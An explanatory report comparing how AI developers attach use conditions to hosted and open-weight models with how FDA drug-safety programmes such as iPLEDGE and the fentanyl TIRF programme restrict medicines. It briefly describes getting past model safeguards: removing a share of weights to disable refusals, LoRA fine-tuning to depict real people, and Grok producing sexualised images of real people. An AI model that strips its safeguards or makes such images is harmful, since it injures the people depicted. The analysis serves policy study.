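# Can use conditions on released AI models be enforced? Lessons from restricted medicines

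## What does it mean to attach use conditions to an AI model?

A use condition is a rule that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model sets about what other people may do with it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to use ChatGPT and the company's other services for harassment, weapons development and academic dishonesty, among other things. Developers of image generators commonly forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Whether such rules can be enforced depends largely on how users get access to the model and on what kind of document or technical control carries the rule. Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for much longer, with medicines that are both useful and dangerous, and their experience is worth comparing with the AI case.

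### Weights, fine-tuning and release

For most purposes, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Engineers train a model by starting with random weights and adjusting them repeatedly until its predictions improve. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, describes the weights as the formula for the billions of numerical operations that turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. The file does nothing without a program to carry out those operations, but anyone who has the weights can usually write or find one, so whoever has the file more or less has the model.

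Users can also change a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model slightly further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and so trains an image model on photographs of cows. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small add-on to the original weights without changing them. It requires as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. The same procedure works just as well with 20 photographs of a particular person.

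Developers release models in three main ways. A hosted model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to users it has identified and approved. These categories are not perfectly distinct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum with several grades of hosted access, including services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. A restricted release may also be hosted. For example, Black Forest Labs' *Early Access Program* (2026) gives selected customers access to unreleased versions of the company's FLUX image models, and the company can revoke that access.

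How well use conditions work depends on what the developer can still do after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the number of requests, notice unusual activity, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy.

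### What carries a condition

Most people encounter use conditions in an acceptable use policy (AUP), a list of forbidden and restricted uses that the developer writes alone and applies to everyone who uses the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. An AUP has no legal force by itself, so developers write it into terms of service or a licence that the user accepts. Many open-weight developers have no AUP. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and found that the documentation of only 106 referred to an AUP. Nearly all of the 500 had a model card, which describes the model and often lists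 uses its makers did not intend. Klyman distinguishes this kind of advice from a prohibition.

A model licence gives whoever downloads the weights permission to use, change and pass them on. The developer can make that permission depend on what they do with the weights. A behavioural-use clause prohibits particular uses, whoever the user is. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same terms on the next recipient. The developer can instead choose a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which imposes almost no conditions.

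Large customers, such as government departments or cloud companies that resell access, often negotiate their own contracts with the developer instead. The terms can be stricter or looser than the public ones. OpenAI reserves the right to exempt partners from some of its prohibitions, case by case, for an approved use and under conditions that it may put in writing. Outsiders seldom see such contracts, and Klyman worries that regulators and the public may therefore be mistaken about which uses a developer allows.

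Unlike all of these, a technical safeguard doesn't depend on the user's agreement. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or the host places a filter between the user and the model, and the safeguard applies to everyone whose requests pass through it. But safeguards block less than the written rules prohibit. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their developers' terms prohibited. They also cite research in which removing three per cent of a model's weights was enough to disable its refusals, though this requires access to the weights.

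### What "enforceable" means here

Lawyers usually call a term enforceable if a court would uphold it. That is too narrow for this subject. A company can cut off a customer without going near a court, and a judgment is worth little against a user nobody can find. It seems better to treat enforceability as a matter of degree, and to ask five things about any condition:

1. **Is the user legally bound?** The user must have accepted the condition, or received the model under it, in a way that a court would recognise.
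2. **Can anyone see a breach?** Somebody has to be in a position to notice the forbidden use and connect it to a user.
3. **Is anyone able and willing to act?** This could be the developer, a host, a public authority or the person harmed. Having the power is one thing and choosing to use it is another.
4. **Does the sanction hurt or stop the user?** A penalty may deter or it may physically prevent. Some do neither.
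5. **Does the condition follow the product to the next holder?** Models and their outputs change hands, and the next person may never have heard of the rule.

A condition can still work when the answer to some of these five questions is no. For example, a host can sometimes manage without a binding contract, because a filter stops even users who never agreed to anything. Being unable to detect breaches is harder to get around, since nobody can punish a breach that nobody knows about. People may also comply with a condition that fails most of the test. Klyman expects companies to follow open-weight developers' policies mostly out of legal caution, and points out that most individuals don't want to make the forbidden material. The five questions are about what happens to people who do want to make it.

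### One clause, two models

Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, prohibits users from realistically depicting a real person in a sexual or intimate manner "without their verified, documented, and informed consent". The company applies this clause to its hosted service, its downloadable models and anything people build from them. The rule is fairly ordinary. OpenAI also bans non-consensual intimate content, and Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* has a similar prohibition.

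Suppose a man asks the hosted version to undress a colleague in a photograph. The clause binds him about as well as such a clause can bind anyone, because he deals directly with the company and uses its service on its terms. The company can also see his photograph and his request, which pass through its computers, where it runs filters for sexual content. But it cannot tell whether the colleague consented, because the picture would look the same if she had signed a release. A cautious host therefore has a reason to block all such requests, even those involving consenting adults.

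The company can also act, by refusing the request or banning the man. But a host that can act may not be willing to, as the case of Grok showed. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on the social network X. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* how X users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, in late 2025 and early 2026, and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. xAI then promised to do better. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that an investigation had still found explicit AI-generated material on the platform. xAI ran the service throughout, so a lack of access to the model cannot explain the failure.

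If the host bans the man, the ban applies only to that service. He may open another account, switch to a less careful company, or stop using hosted models altogether. He cannot pass on the model, because he never had it, but he can pass on the picture. Henderson and Lemley explain that terms of service bind, at most, the people who dealt with the company, so they would not bind someone who only received the picture.

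Now suppose he downloads one of the company's open-weight models, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, and runs it at home. On paper, he has promised more than before. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, anyone who downloads the model agrees not to generate non-consensual intimate images, and either to run content filters or to have the output reviewed before distributing it. Whether a court would uphold a licence over model weights is uncertain. But a smaller model in the same family, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, is licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no such prohibition. Black Forest Labs words its usage policy to cover that model too, but Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights rules out a separate list of forbidden uses. If they are right, a man who chose the smaller model may have made no promise about how he will use it.

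In either case nobody watches him work, so the breach comes to light only if he publishes a picture or a fine-tuned version of the model. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable versions designed to depict identifiable people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Not every version has a sexual purpose, though the labels on many suggest one. The figures don't include the pictures people made with these versions on their own machines, which can't be counted.

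Black Forest Labs could try to act against him. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company looks for patterns of misuse in the open developer community, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, and may ban offenders. The company also tries to make the model bad at the forbidden task before release, and reports that extra training reduced such vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent in tests it commissioned from an outside firm, Cinder. The tests did not measure what happens after fine-tuning with LoRA, which is how people made most of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, so the result is better evidence about casual users than determined ones. The company could in principle go to court, but as of 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone to enforce a responsible-use term. They considered image generators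 a perfect test case. The colleague in the photograph cannot rely on the licence, because Black Forest Labs excludes any rights for third parties, so she would have to look for a remedy elsewhere in the law.

The sanction is weak as well. The man's licence ends automatically when he breaks it, and he must then stop using the model, but the file on his disk still runs as before. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require businesses that pay to run the models on their own machines to delete a model if the company tells them to. An identifiable firm with a legal department will probably comply, but an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to delete anything.

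The licence also has a flow-down clause for the next holder, which requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the terms. Some people comply, including at least one Hugging Face user who re-uploaded FLUX.2 [klein] 9B with the licence file. But ethical restrictions often disappear from view as people rework models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face and traced which models were built from which. Among descendants of models that carried ethical restrictions, the share that still showed any such restriction halved with every 1.31 steps of fine-tuning, merging or similar reworking. This measures visible labels, not legal duties. A restriction might still bind someone who cannot see it, but that person is unlikely to obey it.

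### Why compare models with medicines?

Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators approve them for stated purposes but don't directly oversee how doctors, pharmacists and patients use them. Doctors often prescribe a medicine for a purpose outside its approved label, which is known as off-label use. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) likens this to using AI models for purposes their makers declared out of scope. For some of the most dangerous medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration also requires a special safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which may require doctors and pharmacies to be certified first. The most obvious difference is that a model file can be copied. A patient who runs out of pills has to go back to a pharmacist, who can refuse, but a person who has downloaded a model can keep using it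 and give copies to others without going back to anyone. Hosted models are more like medicines in this respect, because the user needs the host for every new output.

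## How do drug regulators attach conditions to a medicine?

Every approved medicine in the United States comes with a label that states its uses and dangers. For most medicines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the label enough. For a few dozen, it also requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which the manufacturer must set up and run. LaCivita's *Overview of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) for Health Care Providers* reports 61 active programmes in June 2021. Of these, 55 included elements to assure safe use (ETASU), the parts of a REMS that can stop a patient from getting the medicine.

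### Where the REMS came from

The FDA restricted some medicines long before Congress passed a law for that purpose. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine first sold as Accutane, can cause severe birth defects, and a programme to prevent pregnancy in patients taking it began in 1988. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which had injured thousands of babies in other countries around 1960, under a rule that allowed it to restrict distribution. Two other medicines, Lotronex and Tysabri, left the market for safety reasons and returned with risk management plans. In both cases, the practical alternative to restricting the medicine was keeping it off the market, and the later law includes the same idea.

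Congress passed that law as part of the FDA Amendments Act, which was enacted on 27 September 2007, and it took effect 180 days later. It became section 355-1 of the federal food and drug laws, titled *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (REMS) in the U.S. Code. The Act also required some older programmes to become REMS. One was iPLEDGE, the programme for isotretinoin. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, it started in 2005 and became a REMS in 2010 without much change for patients or doctors.

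### What the FDA can require

The FDA can demand a REMS if it decides that one is necessary to ensure that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The law tells it to consider six factors:

- how many people are likely to use the medicine
- how serious their disease is
- how much benefit to expect
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the known or possible side effects are, and how often the same problems occur in these patients anyway
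- whether the medicine is a "new molecular entity", roughly an active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before

The law doesn't specify how to weigh these factors against each other. The FDA can require a programme when it approves the medicine, or later if new safety information appears. The manufacturer drafts the programme and the FDA reviews it. If the medicine is already on the market, the manufacturer normally has 120 days to submit a draft.

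A timetable for assessing whether the programme works is the only mandatory part of a brand-name REMS. The FDA can add a Medication Guide (a leaflet for the patient) or a plan for informing doctors about the risk. For medicines that people might abuse or overdose on, it can require special packaging or a safe means of disposal. Most of these components inform people, and none requires a pharmacist to refuse to dispense a medicine.

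ETASU are different, and the FDA needs a stronger reason to impose them. The medicine must be effective but so risky that the FDA could not approve it, or would have to withdraw it, without them. If the FDA first approved the medicine without ETASU, it must also find that the milder components aren't sufficient. The law lists six kinds:

1. Prescribers must have particular training, experience or certification.
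2. Pharmacies and others who dispense the medicine must have certification.
3. Patients may receive the medicine only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
4. Whoever dispenses the medicine must first have evidence of safe-use conditions, such as a laboratory test result.
5. Each patient must undergo monitoring.
6. Each patient must enrol in a registry.

The FDA often combines several of these. One of LaCivita's examples is Fintepla, a medicine for seizures in a rare form of childhood epilepsy. It can damage heart valves, so patients need heart scans.

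If a programme uses the second, third or fourth element, the FDA can also require an implementation system, through which the manufacturer monitors whether pharmacies, doctors and others are doing their part and works to improve their performance. The U.S. Code requires only "reasonable steps", so the manufacturer doesn't have to guarantee that every pharmacist complies.

The same law limits what the FDA can require. ETASU must be proportionate to the specific risk on the label and, given that risk, must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug". The FDA must especially consider patients who have life-threatening diseases, functional limitations, or trouble getting health care, such as those in rural areas. As far as practicable, ETASU should also resemble those for other medicines with similar risks and fit existing distribution systems. Within 30 days of imposing an element,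 the FDA must publish it and explain how it will reduce the risk.

The manufacturer must normally assess the programme within 18 months of approval, within three years, and again in the seventh year. Each assessment must address how far the programme is meeting its goals and whether any goal or element should change. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments, or drop them after three years if it finds that the risks are under control. Manufacturers of generics don't have to submit an assessment timetable, but their products are subject to the same or comparable ETASU.

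### One prescription for isotretinoin

Suppose a dermatologist wants to prescribe isotretinoin to a woman of 25 who could become pregnant. The dermatologist must already have certification from iPLEDGE, and so must the pharmacy. The pharmacy also needs an authorised representative, who trains all staff involved in dispensing isotretinoin when the pharmacy enrols and every year after that. The prescription then goes through these steps:

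1. The dermatologist enrols the patient in iPLEDGE, explains the risk of birth defects and records that she can get pregnant. She has to agree to use contraception.
2. She takes pregnancy tests in a medical setting, such as a doctor's office or a laboratory. The dermatologist interprets the results and enters them in the iPLEDGE system.
3. The dermatologist writes a prescription for no more than 30 days' supply.
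4. The pharmacist requests a risk management authorisation from the system, through its website or by telephone. Without this authorisation the pharmacist may not dispense the medicine.
5. The patient collects the medicine, with a Medication Guide, within a seven-day window. If she misses the window, she needs another pregnancy test. If she hasn't yet had her first dose, she must take that test in a medical setting too.
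6. For the next month's supply she needs another test, a new prescription and a new authorisation, because iPLEDGE doesn't allow refills.

The programme is enforced mainly at the fourth step. The pharmacist doesn't have to judge whether the patient is being careful, or even know much about her, because the system either issues an authorisation or doesn't. Since the supply lasts at most 30 days, a patient who stops complying will run out fairly soon.

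But the system checks records, which can be wrong. Prescribers may now let patients test themselves at home once treatment has started, and the FDA requires prescribers who do this to have procedures against misread or falsified results. A pharmacist can't know whether a patient uses the contraception she agreed to use, just as the host of an image model can't check consent.

The steps also don't test whether the patient has the condition that isotretinoin is meant to treat, which the FDA describes as severe recalcitrant nodular acne, meaning deep acne that other treatments haven't cleared. iPLEDGE exists to prevent exposure of a foetus to the medicine, and its conditions are about that harm, whereas an AI usage policy mostly forbids purposes. iPLEDGE is probably also easier to run, because someone can enter the result of a pregnancy test in a database, and there is no similar result to enter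 for a person's purpose.

A strict system of checks can also block patients who have met every condition. In December 2021 the isotretinoin manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new platform, because the company that ran the old one had stopped supporting it. The transfer of user data went badly, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists couldn't log in. Call centre waits were long, and some problems remained a month later. The FDA required the programme but didn't operate its computer system. It proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers replied that they couldn't introduce either quickly.

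### The changes of 2026

In a November 2023 letter, the FDA told the isotretinoin manufacturers to make iPLEDGE less of a burden and gave them 180 days to propose changes. The agency approved the changes on 9 February 2026 and expected them to take effect 180 days later, in August. In June, however, the National Community Pharmacists Association's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026) gave pharmacies a date of 15 November 2026. On that schedule, almost three years passed between the order and the new rules for pharmacies. Patients could test at home sooner because the FDA had already said it would not object to home testing during and after treatment.

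For patients who can get pregnant, the changes permanently allow home pregnancy tests, at the prescriber's discretion. They also end the 19-day lockout, a waiting period for patients who failed to collect their first prescription in time. These patients can now repeat the test immediately.

The rules become looser still for patients who cannot get pregnant. Their doctors must counsel them at enrolment but no longer have to document counselling every month, and their prescriptions no longer have a final collection date. Pharmacists still need an authorisation for each of these prescriptions. To get one, they must now enter the prescriber's national identification number so that the system can check the prescriber's certification. If the patient never collects the medicine, the pharmacist must cancel the authorisation. NCPA also tells pharmacists who use the system to set up personal accounts.

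Thalidomide and two related medicines, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, have similar programmes. All three treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and can cause birth defects. Women who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests more often than under iPLEDGE. According to Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues, they take two tests before treatment, one a week in the first month, and one every two to four weeks after that. The programmes have also required doctors and patients to complete surveys.

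On 23 November 2026 the FDA told the companies behind the three brand-name products to lighten these programmes too. According to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), the changes will allow home pregnancy tests in some situations, if the health care provider directs it. They will also end the survey before treatment and the six-monthly survey for female patients who cannot become pregnant. Patients will still have to test just as often, and pharmacies will still need a confirmed negative result before dispensing. The changes are modelled on the programme for iberdomide, a newer medicine of the same type that the FDA approved in August 2026. The FDA set no deadline, and the old rules apply until it approves the companies' proposals.

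### What happens to a manufacturer that disobeys

The sanctions fall on the company that holds or is applying for the medicine's approval. The law calls this company the "responsible person", but it is usually called the sponsor. If the sponsor doesn't comply with its REMS, the law treats the medicine as misbranded, even if its label is accurate. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* makes it illegal to ship a misbranded drug across state lines. A separate provision bars a company from shipping a medicine while the company is out of compliance with the REMS. A sponsor that ignores the programme therefore risks losing the right to sell the product.

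Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, federal courts can order a company to stop most such violations, and the section that follows makes them crimes. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a repeat offence or one with intent to defraud carries up to three. The same section provides for civil penalties, which the FDA can impose itself after offering a hearing. The government normally raises the maximum amounts each year for inflation. The eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives the current ones:

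| Violation of a REMS requirement | Maximum in the statute | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Each violation | $250,000 | $377,701 |
| All such violations in one proceeding | $1,000,000 | $1,510,803 |
| First 30 days after written notice | $250,000 | $377,701 |
| Any later 30-day period | $1,000,000 | $1,510,803 |
| All continuing violations in one proceeding | $10,000,000 | $15,108,023 |

These are the 2025 amounts. They did not increase in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data needed to adjust them for inflation (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

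After written notice, the penalty doubles every 30 days until it reaches the monthly maximum. A sponsor that did nothing would reach the overall limit in about a year. That limit, $15 million, isn't much for a company whose medicine has brought in billions, as lenalidomide has. The threat to stop shipments seems much more serious, although carrying it out would also deprive some patients of a medicine they need. The FDA has milder options, starting with a warning letter, and it can also seize the medicine.

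### How the sponsor controls everyone else

The civil penalties for REMS violations don't apply to the dermatologist, the pharmacist or the patient, unless one of them holds the medicine's approval. The FDA likewise inspects sponsors and their contractors, according to LaCivita's joint presentation with Dipti Kalra of the FDA's compliance office. A sponsor can hire another company to run the database, but the sponsor remains legally responsible for making the programme work.

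The law makes the sponsor answerable to the FDA, and the sponsor makes everyone else answerable to itself by controlling supply. It has power over doctors and pharmacies because they want the medicine. A pharmacy without certification can't obtain supplies through the programme, and a prescription from a doctor without certification won't receive an authorisation. Wholesalers have obligations too, because certifying pharmacies would achieve little if wholesalers also supplied uncertified ones.

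The FDA's *NDA 021880/S-069 Supplement Approval* letter of 27 April 2026 to Bristol-Myers Squibb, the sponsor of the original brand of lenalidomide, is an example of this arrangement. It approves changes to a programme that the company shares with makers of generic versions. One change clarifies the audit requirements. The FDA left the policing of the programme to the company, but recommended that it submit two plans for review within 60 days, one for its audits and one for dealing with noncompliance.

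A sponsor loses a sale each time it refuses a customer, so it may be reluctant to find fault with good customers. But it might be too strict with companies that want to make a generic copy. These companies need samples of the original medicine for testing, and a sponsor could cite its safety programme as a reason to withhold them. The U.S. Code forbids sponsors to use ETASU to block or delay the approval of a competitor's product, and the April letter reminded Bristol-Myers Squibb of this.

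### The European counterpart

European regulators can also require measures beyond the label, which they call additional risk minimisation measures. Companies describe these in a risk management plan that regulators review. The measures range from leaflets and patient cards to controlled access, where a patient can get the medicine only after certain checks. National authorities usually settle the details with the company, so the materials can differ between countries.

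Valproate, which treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder, is the best-known example. It can cause malformations and developmental problems in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Since 2018, European rules have allowed girls and women who could become pregnant to take it only if they follow a pregnancy prevention programme. The doctor must assess whether the patient could become pregnant, arrange pregnancy tests, explain the risks and make sure she uses effective contraception. A specialist reviews the treatment at least once a year, and the specialist and the patient complete a form acknowledging the risks. The packaging has a visual warning, and the patient receives a reminder card.

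On paper, this requires much the same precautions as iPLEDGE. But the European programme has no central system that every pharmacist must get authorisation from before dispensing the tablets. If the specialist skips the annual review, nothing in the programme's design automatically stops the next prescription.

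## Have restricted-access drug programmes been obeyed, and have they worked?

It is hard to say whether REMS programmes work, because for years the FDA did not get the data it needed. The best-studied programme, for fast-acting forms of the opioid fentanyl, probably made the most dangerous kind of prescribing less common. But thousands of patients apparently received the medicine in breach of its main safety rule, and the manufacturers reported no action against any of the doctors who prescribed it.

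### What the inspector general found

The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has an inspector general to audit its agencies. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013) covers the first years of the REMS system, from 2008 to 2011. Auditors examined the manufacturers' latest assessments of 49 programmes, along with the FDA's reviews of those assessments. They didn't judge for themselves whether each programme was meeting its goals. They counted what the FDA's own reviewers had concluded:

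| Strictest part of the programme | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA did not say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication Guide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| ETASU | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Seven of the 49 programmes succeeded, but the test was severe. A programme had to meet every one of its goals, and many of the goals were about what people knew. In the 21 programmes that fell short, the FDA's reviewers most often pointed to poor awareness of the risks among patients (14 programmes) or prescribers (12). A patient can forget what a leaflet said and still take the medicine safely. The figures also include 30 programmes without ETASU, a kind that has since become rare. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counted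 59 programmes with ETASU out of 63 in May 2023.

The gaps in the data seem more worrying than the failures. Of the 49 assessments, 23 lacked information the FDA had requested. One manufacturer didn't report how many pharmacies lost their authorisation for breaking the rules, or how much of the medicine it shipped compared with how much patients ordered. These numbers are close to the most direct evidence of compliance that a programme can produce. But the FDA could not punish the omission, because its assessment plans, unlike the REMS itself, were not enforceable.

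Some manufacturers also broke rules that the FDA could enforce. Seven assessments lacked a legally required evaluation of whether the ETASU were meeting their goal. Ten assessments arrived 3 to 70 days late. The FDA had taken no enforcement action over any of this since the system began in 2008.

The FDA was also slow. It aimed to review most assessments within 60 days but missed that target in 28 of 29 cases, though usually not by much (the median review took 69 days). Problems tended to persist. In programmes with an earlier assessment on file, reviewers identified 19 of the 22 deficiencies again in the next one.

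### Why counting pregnancies is not enough

The law requires the FDA to evaluate the ETASU of at least one medicine a year. By the end of 2011 it had approved 32 programmes with ETASU and evaluated one of them, iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin programme. FDA and industry representatives found that evaluation difficult because they had no data on isotretinoin use before the programme and couldn't separate the programme's effect on use from other influences.

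Warnings alone seem to have failed for isotretinoin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017), the medicine carried warnings against use in pregnancy from its approval in 1982, but reports of malformed babies emerged the next summer. The package insert then gained more prominent warnings, and letters about the danger went to 500,000 prescribers and 60,000 pharmacists. The manufacturer still had to introduce the prevention programme of 1988.

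It is harder to tell how much the later, stricter rules added. Isotretinoin's manufacturers keep a registry of pregnancies, but it doesn't show how many the programme prevented. Comparing its count with those for thalidomide and lenalidomide wouldn't answer the question either. Women who take those medicines are tested for pregnancy more often, so a lower count for them might mean that the tests work, but it might also reflect the patients' ages, since multiple myeloma mostly affects older people and severe acne mostly affects younger ones. A fair comparison would need the number of pregnancies per patient able to conceive, over the same length of treatment.

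### Two opioid programmes

In 2020 the HHS Office of Inspector General published another review, this time of two opioid programmes, using documents from 2011 to 2017. One programme covered long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone, and consisted mainly of training for prescribers. The manufacturers repeatedly missed their targets for how many prescribers to train. Their data were also too poor for the FDA to tell whether the programme was reducing addiction, overdoses and other harm. The FDA often sent its comments so late that manufacturers had no time to respond before the next assessment was due.

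In 2018 the FDA stopped trying to measure outcomes for these medicines and focused its goals on voluntary training instead. This made success easier to measure, but whether doctors took a course matters much less than whether fewer patients were harmed. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended making the training compulsory, and the FDA disagreed. The auditors concluded that REMS programmes were poorly suited to a fast-moving crisis. Education takes time to change prescribing habits, and some opioid manufacturers had undermined the safety messages in their own programmes with deceptive marketing.

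The other programme covered transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) medicines, which are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. They were approved only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and are tolerant to them. Tolerance means, roughly, that the patient has taken the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week or longer. In patients without tolerance, any dose could slow breathing enough to be life-threatening. Breaking the label's tolerance condition was therefore more dangerous than breaking its cancer condition.

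### The rules for fast-acting fentanyl

The shared programme for all TIRF medicines began in March 2012. Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, describe how it worked for patients outside hospital:

1. The doctor studied educational material, passed a knowledge test and enrolled, and had to repeat this every two years.
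2. The pharmacy enrolled and chose a pharmacist to train its staff.
3. The doctor counselled the patient, and both signed an agreement about the risks.
4. When the patient brought in a prescription, the pharmacy's computer asked the programme's system to confirm that the doctor, pharmacy and patient were all enrolled.

The TIRF programme looks a lot like iPLEDGE, but its fourth step was much weaker. iPLEDGE's system checks for a pregnancy test result, whereas the TIRF system confirmed only that the patient was enrolled, not that the patient was tolerant to opioids. Patients were enrolled automatically with their first prescription. The signed agreement could arrive up to ten working days later, and the patient could fill up to three prescriptions in the meantime.

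Pergolizzi and colleagues doubted from the start that the programme would be enough. They cited a national survey in which 71% of people who used opioids non-medically had got them from a friend or relative, and rules for doctors and pharmacies would not reach those friends and relatives. They also saw that success would be hard to define, because a fall in overdoses might mean that the programme had stopped misuse, or only that it had made the medicine harder to get for everyone, including cancer patients in pain.

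### Did prescribing change?

Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, examined this using claims from Medicare Part D, the US public prescription insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. The claims covered 99,601 TIRF prescriptions for 10,472 patients from 2010 to 2014. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates the level and trend of something before an event and then tests whether either changed afterwards.

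Before the programme, an average of 30% of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. This share dropped by about 22%, or roughly six percentage points, when the programme began, though the size of that drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 6% to 36%). The share then fell by around half a percentage point a month until the data ended.

Total TIRF prescribing fell by 27%, but only temporarily. Opioid prescribing as a whole showed no such drop, so the programme is a likely cause. About a year later TIRF prescribing began to rise, and it returned to near its old level even though fewer doctors were prescribing these medicines. The rise coincided with growing sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray made by Insys. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that Insys marketed Subsys aggressively and helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements. If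 so, Insys was helping customers get past restrictions it was supposed to help enforce.

The condition about cancer had little visible effect. Over the whole period, 72% of the prescriptions went to people with no cancer diagnosis in the same calendar year, and in the main analysis the programme made no significant difference to this share. Prescribing fell by 27% both for patients with cancer and for those without it, so the new rules seem to have reduced prescribing to the intended patients as much as to others. When a cancer diagnosis in any year of the study was counted, the share without cancer did fall slightly, but the fall didn't last.

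### What the FDA knew

For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents, including six assessments by the manufacturers from 2012 to 2017 and the FDA's responses. Their study came out in February 2019, less than six weeks before the Medicare study, and gives a much worse impression of the programme.

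For the first few years, the assessments relied largely on surveys. After 12 months, 87% of the prescribers and 86% of the pharmacists surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take TIRF medicines, above the 65% that the FDA and manufacturers had agreed would be adequate. But the manufacturers closed each survey after about 300 responses, and across five rounds only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted took part, each of whom was paid $125. Doctors who answer a survey about a safety programme may well be more careful than those who ignore it.

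In August 2015, more than three years after the programme began, the FDA asked for an analysis of insurance claims. The manufacturers reported that 12,916 of 25,322 TIRF patients, or 51%, had not been opioid-tolerant. In a later analysis, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

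More education might not have helped much. In the 48-month survey, 34% of prescribers said they gave TIRF medicines to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic non-cancer pain. Their most common reasons were that the medicines worked, that they worked fast, and that other medicines had failed. The FDA had already wondered whether such answers showed "a knowledge deficit or a disagreement with how these medicines should be used". Disagreement seems the better explanation for many of these doctors.

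The programme allowed the manufacturers to warn, suspend or remove doctors who broke its rules, and it specifically listed prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance as a violation. But the manufacturers relied on sources such as calls to the programme's call centre, reports from their own contractors and the enrolment database to find violations. They reported no cases from these sources, and so had no doctors to remove, even though the claims data suggested thousands of cases in the same years.

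The FDA had also weakened the written condition. At first, the doctor had to state in the agreement with the patient, "My patient is opioid tolerant". Manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement. The FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood which patients count as tolerant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

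### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Medicare study tested whether prescribing changed when the programme began, and the study of FDA documents assessed whether the programme met its goal, so their findings can both be right. If the share of patients without tolerance fell from 30% to 15%, for example, the programme would have halved a dangerous practice but still failed to meet its goal that no such patient should get the medicine.

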